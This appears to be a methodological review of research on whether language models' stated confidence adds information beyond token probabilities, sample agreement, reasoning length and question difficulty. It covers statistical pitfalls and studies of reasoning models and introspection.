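Making the baseline less noisy is often easier. Suppose a model's chance of giving a particular answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The share of k samples that give this answer has a reliability of k/(k + 2), which is 0.71 for five samples and 0.91 for twenty. If a confidence report adds information to the agreement of five samples but not to that of twenty, it was mostly making up for the small number of samples. Token probabilities have no sampling error, but they can still measure the model's confidence poorly, for instance when it splits its probability between "1869" and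 "In 1869".

### Confidence that hardly varies

When a model gives nearly every answer the same confidence, its confidence reports give an observer little information. In a preregistered study, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026), seven small models answered 524 trivia questions and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the confidences were 95 or higher, and the lowest share for any model was 72.4%. Two models never gave a confidence below 50. The AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, where 0.5 is chance.

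Cacioli also tried to predict stated confidence from token probability, and measured R² on answers not used for fitting. The median across models was 0.06 and the mean was −0.60. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average confidence. The mean was negative mostly because of one model, Qwen2.5-3B, which scored −4.61. Its confidence varied so little that even small prediction errors were large by comparison.

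An R² near zero here mainly reflects how little the stated confidences varied, so it is weak evidence that they have a source separate from token probability. The R² of 10% for Gemma 3 27B is harder to explain this way, because that model's confidences were more spread out.

A nearly constant confidence report can add little information. Suppose 640 of 1,000 answers are right, and the model states a confidence of 99 for all but 30 of them. Even if all 30 exceptions are wrong, which is the best case for finding errors, the AUROC is only 0.54, and the report removes only 0.05 of the 0.94 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is right.

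Cacioli concludes that a system cannot act on a signal that is the same for 97% of inputs. That seems too strong, since a system could withhold the other 3% of its answers and avoid an error whenever one of them is wrong. But one would need a lot of data to know that the rare reports of low confidence are trustworthy, and in a study of 524 questions, 3% is only about 16 answers.

Cacioli averaged confidence over the seven models and found that the average correlated with question difficulty at 0.50. He takes this as a sign that the models have information that is mostly lost in their individual reports. That may be true, but an observer who sees the question can partly judge its difficulty without the models' reports.

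Asking for confidence in a different way may produce more varied reports, but it can also change the answers. Cacioli tried a prompt with ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Five of the seven models got between 0.2% and 4.2% of the questions right with this prompt, compared with at least 59% with the numerical one.

### Screening reports before using them

Clinical psychologists check whether a patient has answered a questionnaire in a distorted way before they interpret the scores. In *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), Cacioli adapts this check to language models. Twenty models answered 524 questions, and after most answers each model decided whether to keep or withdraw the answer. The check classes a model's decisions as invalid if it keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers, withdraws at least half of its right ones, or withdraws right answers more often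 than wrong ones. Another rule flags models that withdraw most of the answers that other models usually keep.

Among the four models that failed, the decision to keep an answer had an average correlation of −0.20 with correctness, compared with 0.18 among the other sixteen. Almost all of that negative average comes from DeepSeek-R1, at −0.80, while the other three were close to zero.

As with the reversed scales described earlier, a correlation of −0.80 is strong evidence about correctness, but anyone who takes the report at face value could be misled. A follow-up study, *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), found that DeepSeek-R1 was right on 85.3% of all questions but on only 11.3% of the tenth it ranked as most reliable. Anyone who dropped this model because of the screen would lose a strong predictor of correctness.

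The screen can also pass a report that adds no information. A simulated model that kept a random 80% of its answers passed. The redundant report in the first 1,000-answer example would also pass, since the model said "confident" about 47% of its wrong answers and held back on 26% of its right ones. The screen quickly finds saturated or reversed scales, but it uses no baseline, so it can't show that a report adds to one.

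### Pooling models and tasks

Pooling results from different models can make confidence reports look informative when they only indicate which model answered. Suppose model A always states a confidence of 90 and gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, while model B always states 70 and gets 500 of 1,000 right. The AUROC is 0.5 within each model but 0.74 when the two are pooled, because right answers come more often from A and wrong ones from B. The reports add nothing for an observer who already knows which model answered.

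In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six models had to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Confidence differed far more from model to model than it did between any one model's right and wrong answers.

| Model | Mean confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.7 | +0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88.0 | +0.02 (not significant) |
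| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.3 | −0.14 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73.3 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | −0.27 |

When the models saw the texts without any context, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and DeepSeek V4 23% of the time. A regression on all six models together would therefore associate high stated confidence with wrong answers, partly because of differences between the models. This would be misleading for Claude Fable 5, which was right slightly more often when it stated higher confidence.

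The negative correlations may not extend far beyond this test. It used only three texts on one topic, chosen to contradict stereotypes, with the youngest writer giving the most formal answer. Questions picked to mislead tend to produce confident errors. A negative correlation may also only reflect a model's high confidence about the one text it usually misplaced. The p-values are too small because the three matches in a session depend on each other.

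The remedy is to give each model and task its own intercept in the regression, so that the baseline includes differences in average accuracy. Each model also needs its own slope, because with a common slope a positive relation in one model and a negative relation in another would partly cancel, and useful reports could look useless. The same holds for subjects, as in the earlier example of history and arithmetic.

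### Missing reports

Models do not always give a confidence that a program can read. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) measured how often a number could be extracted from the answers of 15 small open models. Its main analyses covered ten instruction-tuned models on five tests, each with five versions of the prompt. On SST-2, a test that asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for 1 of 500 answers under one version of the prompt and for 94% to 99% under three others. Only the wording of the original question changed between versions, not the request for confidence. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the worst case from 0.2% to 32%.

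Leaving out unreadable reports is harmless only if they are unrelated to what the study measures. In Cacioli's study of small models, 18.8% of the reports on correct answers were unreadable, against 10.1% of those on incorrect ones. If 640 of 1,000 answers were correct, these rates would remove about 157 answers, 77% of them correct. Accuracy among the remaining answers would be 62% instead of 64%. An unreadable report would be mild evidence that the answer was correct, and a study that dropped those answers would lose this evidence.

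When averaging stated confidence, Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded any combination of model, test and prompt in which fewer than 80% of the reports were readable. This rule removes the worst cases, but the example with 157 missing reports would still pass it. It is better to keep every answer and treat "no readable report" as one more value of the report. If a researcher drops answers, the regressions with and without the report must use the same remaining answers, or the comparison will mix the effect of the report with the effect of dropping answers.

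### Baselines that are too weak

An auxiliary output can also look useful because the researcher has computed the baseline badly. Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question gives a probability of 0.30 to "B", 0.10 to the other letters together, and 0.60 to words such as "The" that might begin an explanation. The raw probability of its answer is 0.30, but dividing that by the total for all the letters gives 0.75. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that the choice between these two versions changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average, and by as much as 0.825.

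Some of that shift came from a fault they report in their pipeline. The rule that picked the model's answer for measuring confidence sometimes chose a different letter from the rule that graded it. With a single rule, the average change was 0.114 and the median only 0.017, so the choice between raw and corrected probability matters a lot in some settings but very little in most. This choice can affect ranking as well as calibration, because the total probability on the answer letters varies between questions. Stated confidence might therefore add information to the raw probability but not to the corrected one.

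Grading rules can also distort the outcome. Karmakar and Chatterjee had models reason before answering questions from the science test ARC-Challenge. For five of the models, accuracy was 10% to 20% under one grading rule and 47% to 71% under another, applied to the same text. Under the stricter rule, a response counted as correct only if the correct letter appeared at the start of the response or of its last line, so any signal related to the response's layout would have helped predict "correctness".

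Even with a good baseline, the regression may also fit the baseline's relationship to accuracy poorly. Suppose answers with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are right 30%, 35% and 90% of the time. If a model reports "confident" whenever the token probability is above 0.8, the report adds no information beyond that probability. But a logistic regression with a linear term for token probability can't fit the jump in accuracy between 0.7 and 0.9, so adding the report improves the fit. This apparent gain disappears if the regression fits a separate accuracy for each token probability, or a flexible curve.

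### Misused tests of the gain

The DeLong test for a change in AUROC performed badly in the simulations of Vickers and colleagues. Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012) explain part of the reason in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models*. The test assumes that chance differences between the two AUROCs follow a bell curve, but these differences don't follow one when the models are nested and the added predictor is unrelated to the outcome. This makes the test too conservative. Demler and colleagues advise researchers to test only whether the new predictor is associated with the outcome in the regression and, if it is, to estimate the change in AUROC with a confidence interval. Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2013) give much the same advice in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*.

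The DeLong test is valid in the setting its inventors intended. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains that the researcher must train and fix both models before comparing them on an independent sample.

Cross-validation never tests a model on answers it was trained on, but its results are not independent of one another. In ten-fold cross-validation, each tenth of the data serves once as the test set while the other nine tenths train the model, so any two training sets share eight ninths of their data. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, examined 210 studies in leading journals and found that 97% used tests that ignore this dependence.

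Zeng and colleagues also simulated pairs of models with equal expected performance, where a proper test should find a difference 5% of the time. The usual tests found one about 19% of the time. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times, which many researchers do to get more stable estimates, raised the rate to 77%. The DeLong test, tried on one of the four datasets, found a difference 21% of the time without repetition and 77% with it. It can therefore miss real gains when researchers apply it to the data they used to fit the models, and find false gains when they apply it to cross-validated predictions. The simulations did not include nested models, such as a model with and without a confidence report, so the rates may differ in that case.

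One proposed modification of cross-validation repeatedly splits the data in half so that researchers can estimate how strongly the results depend on each other. With language models, a simpler solution is often available, because researchers can easily collect more answers and set some aside for a single final test.

### A study design

A study of whether stated confidence adds to token probability could avoid most of these errors in five steps.

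1. Fix the answer first. Record and grade it, then ask for the confidence in a follow-up message, so that the request cannot change the answer.
2. Choose the strongest cheap baseline. This means the corrected token probability, the subject of the question and any other signal that is already available, with a curve where a straight line does not fit. If the baseline includes sample agreement, check whether the gain survives when the number of samples goes up.
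3. Hold out whole questions. If several models answer a question, or one model answers it several times, all of those answers belong on the same side of the split.
4. Test within each model and task, and count a missing report as a value of its own.
5. Report the size of the gain on the held-out answers with an interval, along with the share of missing reports and the share that take the most common value.

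The interval matters because gains are often small compared with their uncertainty. In the second 1,000-answer example, the report added 0.07 bits per answer. If a researcher had fixed both regressions in advance and found the same counts in 1,000 held-out answers, the 95% interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.10 bits. With only 100 answers in the same proportions, it would run from about −0.02 to 0.16 bits, which includes both no gain and twice the measured gain.

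## Does a stated confidence add to the probabilities behind the answer?

Early studies mostly compared stated confidence with other signals rather than testing whether it added information to them. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had models rate proposed answers as true or false and used the probability of "true" as the confidence. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the probabilities models stated with their answers were better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities, estimated by sampling. The same year, Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which reviews these comparisons, shows that which signal does better can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

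Training may explain part of the disagreement. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that token probabilities can be well calibrated in models trained only to predict text, and that later training on human feedback worsens their calibration. But better calibration does not show that stated confidence adds information. Only a test that uses stated confidence and token probabilities together can show whether it does.

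### One answer, two outcomes

Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind ran such a test in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question with a single digit. In a separate call, it saw the question and its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be correct, choosing one of ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In another call, it gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. In the last step, the model decided whether to show its answer to a user or abstain. It had not been told about this decision when it answered and gave its confidence, so Kumaran could use the same signals to predict both correctness and abstention.

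Four models took part without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. They answered short factual questions from SimpleQA, each with three wrong options added, and ten-option science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. The baseline was a corrected token probability:

confidence = exp(ℓ_chosen / T) / Σ exp(ℓ_j / T)

Here ℓ_j is the log-probability of option j, and T is a "temperature" that Kumaran fitted on separate questions. The fitted values ran from 3.4 to 7.8, so the raw probabilities were far too extreme. If one option has a raw probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, T = 5 lowers the 97% to 45%.

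Token probability predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the rating in words and 0.50 to 0.68 for the numerical rating. Kumaran then fitted logistic regressions on every combination of the three signals and split the joint McFadden R² into unique and shared parts, as in the earlier 1,000-answer example.

| Model and test | Unique to token probability | Unique to rating in words | Unique to number | Shared | Joint R² |
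|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | 72% | 4% | 3% | 21% | 0.035 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | 87% | 3% | 0.2% | 10% | 0.063 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 82% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 18% | 0.137 |
| Qwen 3, SimpleQA | 79% | 2% | 0.2% | 19% | 0.128 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | 58% | 13% | 1% | 28% | 0.093 |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 82% | 2% | 1% | 15% | 0.218 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 78% | 2% | 1% | 19% | 0.133 |
| Qwen 3, MMLU-Pro | 42% | 11% | 3% | 44% | 0.154 |

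Token probability alone accounts for 42% to 87% of what the three signals together explain about correctness. The share that only stated confidence explains has a median of 2%. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, that share is 0.2%, which corresponds to a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 0.7 on 2,000 answers. A predictor that adds no information would average 1.

Qwen 3's rating on MMLU-Pro is one of the exceptions in the table. It adds about 0.017 bits per answer, and its statistic is about 11.6, which a redundant rating would reach less than once in 1,000 samples. Stated confidence is close to redundant in most of these eight cases, but not all.

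For abstention, by contrast, the stronger of the two stated confidences uniquely accounts for a median of 34% of what the signals explain, and token probability for 11%. The rating in words is stronger for both Gemma models, and the number is stronger for GPT-4o and Qwen 3.

### Two accounts of the extra signal

Kumaran also compared each signal's AUROC for abstention with its AUROC for correctness. The rating in words had a higher AUROC for abstention than for correctness, by a median of 0.13, while the median difference for token probability was only 0.02. A pure measure of correctness could show the same difference, so this result does not establish that stated confidence contains something besides evidence about the answer.

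Suppose a model states confidences of 30%, 60% and 90% for 100 answers each, all perfectly calibrated, and abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%. Its confidence then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1. It predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.78, because 10 of the answers at 90% are wrong and 30 of the answers at 30% are right. This gap of 0.22 arises even though the confidence contains only an estimate of correctness.

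Kumaran therefore uses the residual test described earlier to separate two accounts. In the first, stated confidence is the model's evidence about the answer plus random noise. In the second, it also reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answers, separately from that evidence. In both, the model abstains when its confidence is too low. Under the first account, the part of stated confidence that token probability doesn't explain should be only noise. Under the second, that part should predict whether the model abstains but not whether its answer is correct.

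After Kumaran removed token probability from the rating in words, what remained of the rating predicted abstention in all eight cases, with a median AUROC of 0.64. For correctness, the median was 0.49. When Kumaran instead removed the rating from token probability, what remained still predicted both, with medians of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention. The original abstention prompt warned that some questions had no correct option. Dropping this warning cut GPT-4o's abstentions on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but stated confidence still leaned towards abstention more than token probability did.

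In several cases the remainder's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5. Kumaran takes this as strong evidence against the first account, since leftover evidence about the answer should rank correct answers above wrong ones. But the procedure itself can produce such values. Among answers with the same stated confidence, the remainder falls as token probability rises, so it ranks the more probable answers below the others. The extreme case is Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where the stated confidence was 100 for almost 99% of answers. The remainder's AUROC there was 0.215, close to the 0.20 that would result from reversing the ranking by token probability, which had an AUROC of 0.80.

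This effect also lowers the abstention figures, so the 0.64 is, if anything, too low. The 0.49 for correctness is less reliable because the effect could be masking a small positive contribution. The regression shares in the table are better evidence that stated confidence adds little.

The test also depends on where the noise comes from. Noise that arises only when the model writes its rating can't affect a decision made in another call. But a model might find the same wrong option persuasive each time it rereads the question. This would raise its confidence and make it less likely to abstain, so the remainder would predict abstention, as it would under the second account. The test therefore can't distinguish a readiness to commit from a persistent misjudgement of the evidence, though this distinction isn't needed if the only aim is to predict correctness.

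The interventions in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* are consistent with either explanation. They indicate that the model forms its stated confidence after the answer instead of taking it from the answer's probabilities. A separate evaluation could in principle detect errors that token probability misses, but in these four models it seldom did.

### Models that reason first

The result changes when models reason before they answer. Kumaran tested four such models on SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and two harder tests, and could get token probabilities for seven combinations of model and test. Stated confidence had a higher AUROC for correctness than token probabilities did in four of the seven.

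One reason is that the answer token's probability no longer reflects much of the uncertainty. Suppose a model weighs options B and C for 2,000 tokens, settles on B, and then writes "B". Given the text before it, "B" is nearly certain, even if the decision was close. Kumaran tried to measure the uncertainty earlier by cutting the reasoning off at 95% of its length and asking for the current answer. On SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, the most likely option already had an average probability above 0.99 at that point.

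Qwen 3 appears in both halves of the study, with reasoning switched off and on, so its results show which signal changed.

| Qwen 3 235B | Token probability | Rating in words |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, no reasoning | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| SimpleQA, reasoning | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| MMLU-Pro, no reasoning | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning | 0.54 | 0.70 |

With reasoning, token probability's score fell by 0.17 on both tests, while stated confidence's score rose by 0.05 on one and fell by 0.02 on the other. Reasoning also changed the answers, raising accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 43% to 87%. Still, stated confidence scored higher than token probability on MMLU-Pro mostly because token probability got worse.

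In the nested regressions, stated confidence had a larger unique share than token probability in six of the seven comparisons, but this probably overstates its advantage. For Gemini 3 Flash on MMLU-Pro, token probability had the higher AUROC, 0.74 against 0.68, yet its unique share was 0.3%, against 94% for stated confidence. Token probability by itself had an R² of only about 0.008 in that comparison, while GPT-4o's token probability, with about the same AUROC on MMLU-Pro, had an R² of at least 0.10.

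The likely cause is a linear term that fits the baseline poorly, as in the earlier example. Nearly all the probabilities are close to 1, and such a term barely distinguishes 0.999 from 0.9999, though that difference counts fully toward AUROC. Log-odds would give a fairer comparison. These shares are also uncertain because Gemini got only about 30 of the 500 questions wrong.

### Does reasoning make stated confidence more informative?

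Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied the amount of reasoning directly. They gave DeepSeek R1-32B 270 open-ended questions, about half on facts and half on mathematics, and fixed how many tokens it used before answering. If the model stopped early, they appended "Wait," to make it continue, and if it reached the limit, they cut it off. It then gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

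With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Average confidence in correct answers stayed at about 95%, while confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%. Accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%, so part of the change could come from the different mix of right and wrong answers.

The fact questions help to rule this out, because 200 tokens of reasoning hardly changed accuracy on them (from 51% to 53%) but raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.84.

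Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty to report, and must first explore alternative answers in writing. The starting AUROC of 0.56 makes this look more plausible than it is. Without reasoning, the AUROC was 0.66 on facts and 0.59 on mathematics, but 0.56 on all questions together. Pooling two subjects can lower the AUROC in this way, as in the earlier example of history and arithmetic, and the model's accuracy in mathematics without reasoning was only 27%. On the fact questions, the model's confidence was already somewhat informative before it reasoned.

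They also compared stated confidence with how much the model's answers varied across repeated samples. They drew ten short answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how spread out the answers were across the groups. When both methods used about 220 tokens, this measure had an AUROC of 0.89 on facts and 0.86 in mathematics, while stated confidence had 0.84 and 0.73. But the sampled answers were less accurate, especially in mathematics, where the most common sampled answer was right 25% of the time and the reasoned answer was right 56% of the time.

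Another experiment tested whether DeepSeek's stated confidence only repeats what is in its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini read the reasoning text without the final answer, listed the candidate answers, and predicted which one DeepSeek would give. The uncertainty of this prediction predicted whether DeepSeek was correct with an AUROC of 0.841, almost equal to the 0.851 of DeepSeek's own stated confidence. The stated confidence may therefore add little for an observer who can read the reasoning, though it would help a lot if they saw only the answer.

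The two signals had similar AUROCs, but their rank correlation was only 0.57, so each might still add information to the other. A regression with both would show whether it did. The prompt also told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence while reasoning, and the example that Podolak and Verma print includes remarks such as "I'm pretty confident about that". The reader model may have used these remarks as well as the alternatives DeepSeek considered.

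Mei and colleagues seem to contradict these findings. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five question sets, and found that more reasoning made the models more overconfident, especially on questions they got wrong. But Mei and colleagues measured calibration, which can get worse while the ranking stays the same. They also compared low, medium and high amounts of reasoning, whereas Podolak and Verma saw the largest gains between no reasoning and a few hundred tokens.

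Even the effect on calibration depends on the task. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) looked at questions with several correct solutions, all of which the model has to find. On these questions, longer reasoning made models less confident and better calibrated. Models that reasoned briefly stayed confident even as the tasks got harder and they missed more solutions.

The length of the reasoning is easy to measure and would make a stronger baseline than the probability of one token. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that output length alone predicted correctness on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with AUROCs from 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models. Grading may explain part of this, because responses that the grader could not match to an option tended to be long and were counted as wrong. Length also transferred poorly to questions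 outside the original domain, where it lost more predictive power than any other signal in six of the eight models.

It is unclear whether stated confidence mostly repeats information already given by the length of the reasoning. Cacioli found that one small reasoning model stated lower confidence after longer reasoning, with a rank correlation of −0.41, or −0.36 after adjusting for question difficulty. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026), most estimated effects of length on confidence were close to zero, and their direction varied between models. The regressions that favour stated confidence in the reasoning models Kumaran tested do not include length, so we can't tell from them how much stated confidence would add once length is taken into account.

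### Without token probabilities

Users who can't see token probabilities must compare stated confidence with signals from text alone. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues divide the available signals into three channels: coverage, geometry and stated confidence. Coverage is whether the right answer is within reach. Geometry is the baseline described earlier, how close the reasoning text is in meaning to a candidate answer.

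In the main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Llama 3.3 70B reasoned about each question five times without seeing any options. A second model drew up lists of possible answers, and a third judged whether the lists contained the correct one. The answering model then saw its own reasoning and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The test covered every combination of three question sets, three answering models and two list-writing models, for 18 settings of about 200 questions each.

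Likelihood-ratio tests found that coverage added information beyond the other two channels in all 18 settings, geometry in 16, and stated confidence in only 6. Chance would produce about one such result at the 5% level, so 6 is more than expected, but it is far from a general result. Some of the other 12 settings may also contain gains too small to detect, because with 200 questions an output with one coefficient must add about 0.014 bits to be significant.

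Adding stated confidence did not improve performance on held-out questions. The median AUROC was 0.80 with coverage and geometry alone and 0.78 with stated confidence added. The AUROC rose in 8 settings and fell in 7. A redundant signal can lower the score because the regression estimates an extra weight from few questions and partly fits noise.

However, coverage is an unusually demanding baseline. The judge computes it by comparing the lists with the correct answer, which a user without an answer key couldn't do. When the lists don't contain the correct answer, no choice from them can be right. Stated confidence does a little better when added to geometry alone, which needs no answer key. Adding it raised the AUROC in 9 of the 18 settings and lowered it in 5, and the median went from 0.66 to 0.69.

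Boubnovski Martell and colleagues also found an error that stated confidence avoids but every score based on votes or geometry makes. Those scores ranked wrong answers higher when none of the five samples had reached the right answer than when at least one had but was outvoted, though a user has no reason to trust the former more. On medical questions, the winning answer's average lead in the vote was 0.97 when it was correct, 0.79 when it was wrong and no sample was right, and 0.33 when it was wrong but at least one sample was right.

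This error is almost unavoidable with votes. When a wrong answer wins even though one of the five samples was right, the votes must have been split, whereas all five can agree on the same mistake when no sample is right.

Across six combinations of model and test, the vote and geometry scores had AUROCs of 0.06 to 0.44 for separating the two groups, where a value below 0.5 means more confidence in the second. Stated confidence scored 0.45 to 0.62, so it was about equal for the two groups, which is the best one could expect. It also helped to separate the second group from correct answers, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.77, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 for vote share. The second group contains the consistent errors that sample agreement misses, which helps to explain why averaging agreement with stated confidence works. Del and colleagues found that this average beat either signal alone in both mathematics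 and the humanities.

### What separates the useful cases

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues also measured how much stated confidence added to geometry on questions with fixed options. The gains of 0.002 and 0.112 mentioned earlier are the smallest and largest in this set.

| Test and model | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence alone | Gain over geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Gemini | 81% | 0.751 | 0.002 |
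| MedQA, Claude | 74% | 0.787 | 0.017 |
| GPQA, Gemini | 65% | 0.628 | 0.055 |
| GPQA, Claude | 51% | 0.580 | 0.006 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemini | 80% | 0.633 | 0.016 |
| MMLU-Pro, Claude | 73% | 0.738 | 0.112 |

The last two columns are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.03. A developer who picked settings by the AUROC of stated confidence alone would choose medical questions (MedQA), where stated confidence added almost nothing.

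Boubnovski Martell and colleagues suggest that stated confidence adds most when the model is competent and gives similar numbers each time it is asked. Claude fits this description on MMLU-Pro. Gemini was more accurate and more consistent than Claude on the same test, but its stated confidence added only 0.016.

The strength of the baseline explains the two extremes better. In other parts of the study, geometry alone had an AUROC of 0.82 for Gemini on MedQA, which left little for stated confidence to add, but only 0.62 to 0.64 for Claude on MMLU-Pro. A weak baseline is not enough for a large gain, though. Geometry was also weak for Gemini on MMLU-Pro, but Gemini's stated confidence was not very informative there either. Gemini's gain of 0.055 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fits this explanation less well, but with fewer than 200 questions it could be partly due to chance.

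Whether stated confidence helps also depends on the model. In the 18 open-ended settings, adding stated confidence to coverage and geometry raised the AUROC in five of Claude's six settings and lowered it in none. For Gemini, the AUROC rose in one setting and fell in four, and for Llama it rose in two and fell in three. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues therefore recommend testing stated confidence in each setting before relying on it.

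A developer has to repeat the test when the way a model answers changes, even if the model stays the same. With reasoning off, Qwen 3's verbal confidence rating uniquely accounted for 11% of what Kumaran's signals explained about correctness on MMLU-Pro. With reasoning on, it accounted for 97%, mainly because the token probability had lost most of its predictive value.

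## Does a model know more about its own errors than an outsider does?

Most of the baselines so far are the answering model's own token probabilities, repeated samples and reasoning. Even if its stated confidence adds information beyond all of these, an outsider might be able to supply the same information, because hard questions tend to look hard to everyone.

Suppose models A and B each answer 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones, and each gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. A reports being confident on 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, but within each group its confidence is unrelated to whether either model succeeds. Both models are then right on 78% of the questions where A is confident and 42% of the rest. A's confidence predicts B's accuracy as well as its own because it tracks how hard the questions are, so the gap between 78% and 42% is not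 evidence of self-knowledge.

A stricter test therefore adds question difficulty and other models' judgements to the baseline. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets the requirement that a model with privileged access to its own state should report on that state better than another model with the same external information.

### A shared scale of difficulty

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six question sets. The sets covered general knowledge (SQuAD), academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), contracts (LegalBench), competition mathematics (MathBench and OmniMath) and scientific programming (SciCode). They withheld some of the usual help, such as the Wikipedia passage in SQuAD or the answer options in MMLU-Pro. Before answering, each model gave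 a brief reason and then said yes or no to whether it could answer correctly without that help.

Moran and Whiting first measured how closely the models agree on which questions are hard. Ordinary correlation understates this agreement when some models answer yes more readily than others. If A answers yes to 80% of questions and B to 40%, and B answers yes only where A does, the two may rank the questions identically and differ only in their cutoffs, yet their answers correlate at just 0.41. The tetrachoric correlation avoids this problem by assuming that each model has a continuous, normally distributed signal across questions and answers yes when the signal reaches its cutoff. It estimates the correlation between the two models' signals, which would be 1 in this example.

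Factor analysis then looks for a few underlying scales that explain the table of correlations. One scale accounted for 55% of the variance on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro, so the models largely share one scale of difficulty on these questions. The evidence for a shared scale is weaker on LegalBench, where the largest scale accounted for 36% and the next for 31%. On the mathematics and programming questions, the bell-curve assumption failed, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

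The shared scale is also an imperfect guide to what models get right. On SQuAD, a question's position on the confidence scale correlated at 0.59 with its position on a similar scale for success. When Moran and Whiting kept only the questions on which 10% to 90% of models were confident and 10% to 90% were right, the correlation fell to 0.23. On OmniMath, it fell from 0.43 to 0.08. Some of this fall would happen anyway, because dropping the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range of both scales.

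### When A is confident and B is not

The variance that the shared scale leaves over could be self-knowledge or noise. To find out which, Moran and Whiting compared the models in pairs. For each question, they subtracted B's confidence from A's (1 for yes, 0 for no) and B's result from A's (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If the models know something about their own abilities, A should do better than B where A says yes and B says no. They measured this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The covariance of the two differences shows the logic, with P for success and C for confidence:

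cov(P_A − P_B, C_A − C_B) = [cov(P_A, C_A) − cov(P_B, C_A)] + [cov(P_B, C_B) − cov(P_A, C_B)]

Each bracket measures how much better a model's confidence predicts its own success than the other model's success. In the example with easy and hard questions, both brackets are zero if B reports confidence the same way A does.

The average correlation was tiny, though larger than chance would produce: 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on OmniMath and 0.072 on MathBench. As a baseline, Moran and Whiting shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each confidence with that model's own result. This removes the two subtracted terms, so the baseline is the correlation expected if each model's confidence predicted only its own success. The real correlations were well below the baseline except on MathBench. A's confidence predicted B's success almost as well as it predicted A's.

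Even the small remainder need not be self-knowledge. If B fails every question, cov(P_B, C_A) is zero, and the first bracket is positive even if A's confidence reflects only how hard the questions look. Moran and Whiting therefore repeated the analysis on pairs with increasingly similar accuracy, and the correlation fell to zero on every benchmark except MathBench. Fewer pairs remain as the allowed accuracy gap narrows, so the analysis could miss a very small effect, but not one large enough to matter to a user.

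### The mathematics exception

On MathBench, the correlation stayed about the same among models of equal accuracy, but it came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had special training in reasoning. The median correlation in these pairs was 0.129. Pairs in which both models or neither had this training showed no significant correlation.

Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models often just solved the problem in the reasons they gave before answering yes or no. They counted a response as solving the problem if it had at least three of five signs, including mathematical notation, numbered steps and phrases such as "which gives". They had no labelled examples to check this rule against, but they inspected a sample by hand.

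They do not count this as self-knowledge, just as lifting a box to find out whether you can is not introspection. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to predict correctness. A report based on an attempt is likely to be more informative than one based on how the question looks, which fits Podolak and Verma's finding that reasoning improves stated confidence. But such a report can take as much computation as the answer itself.

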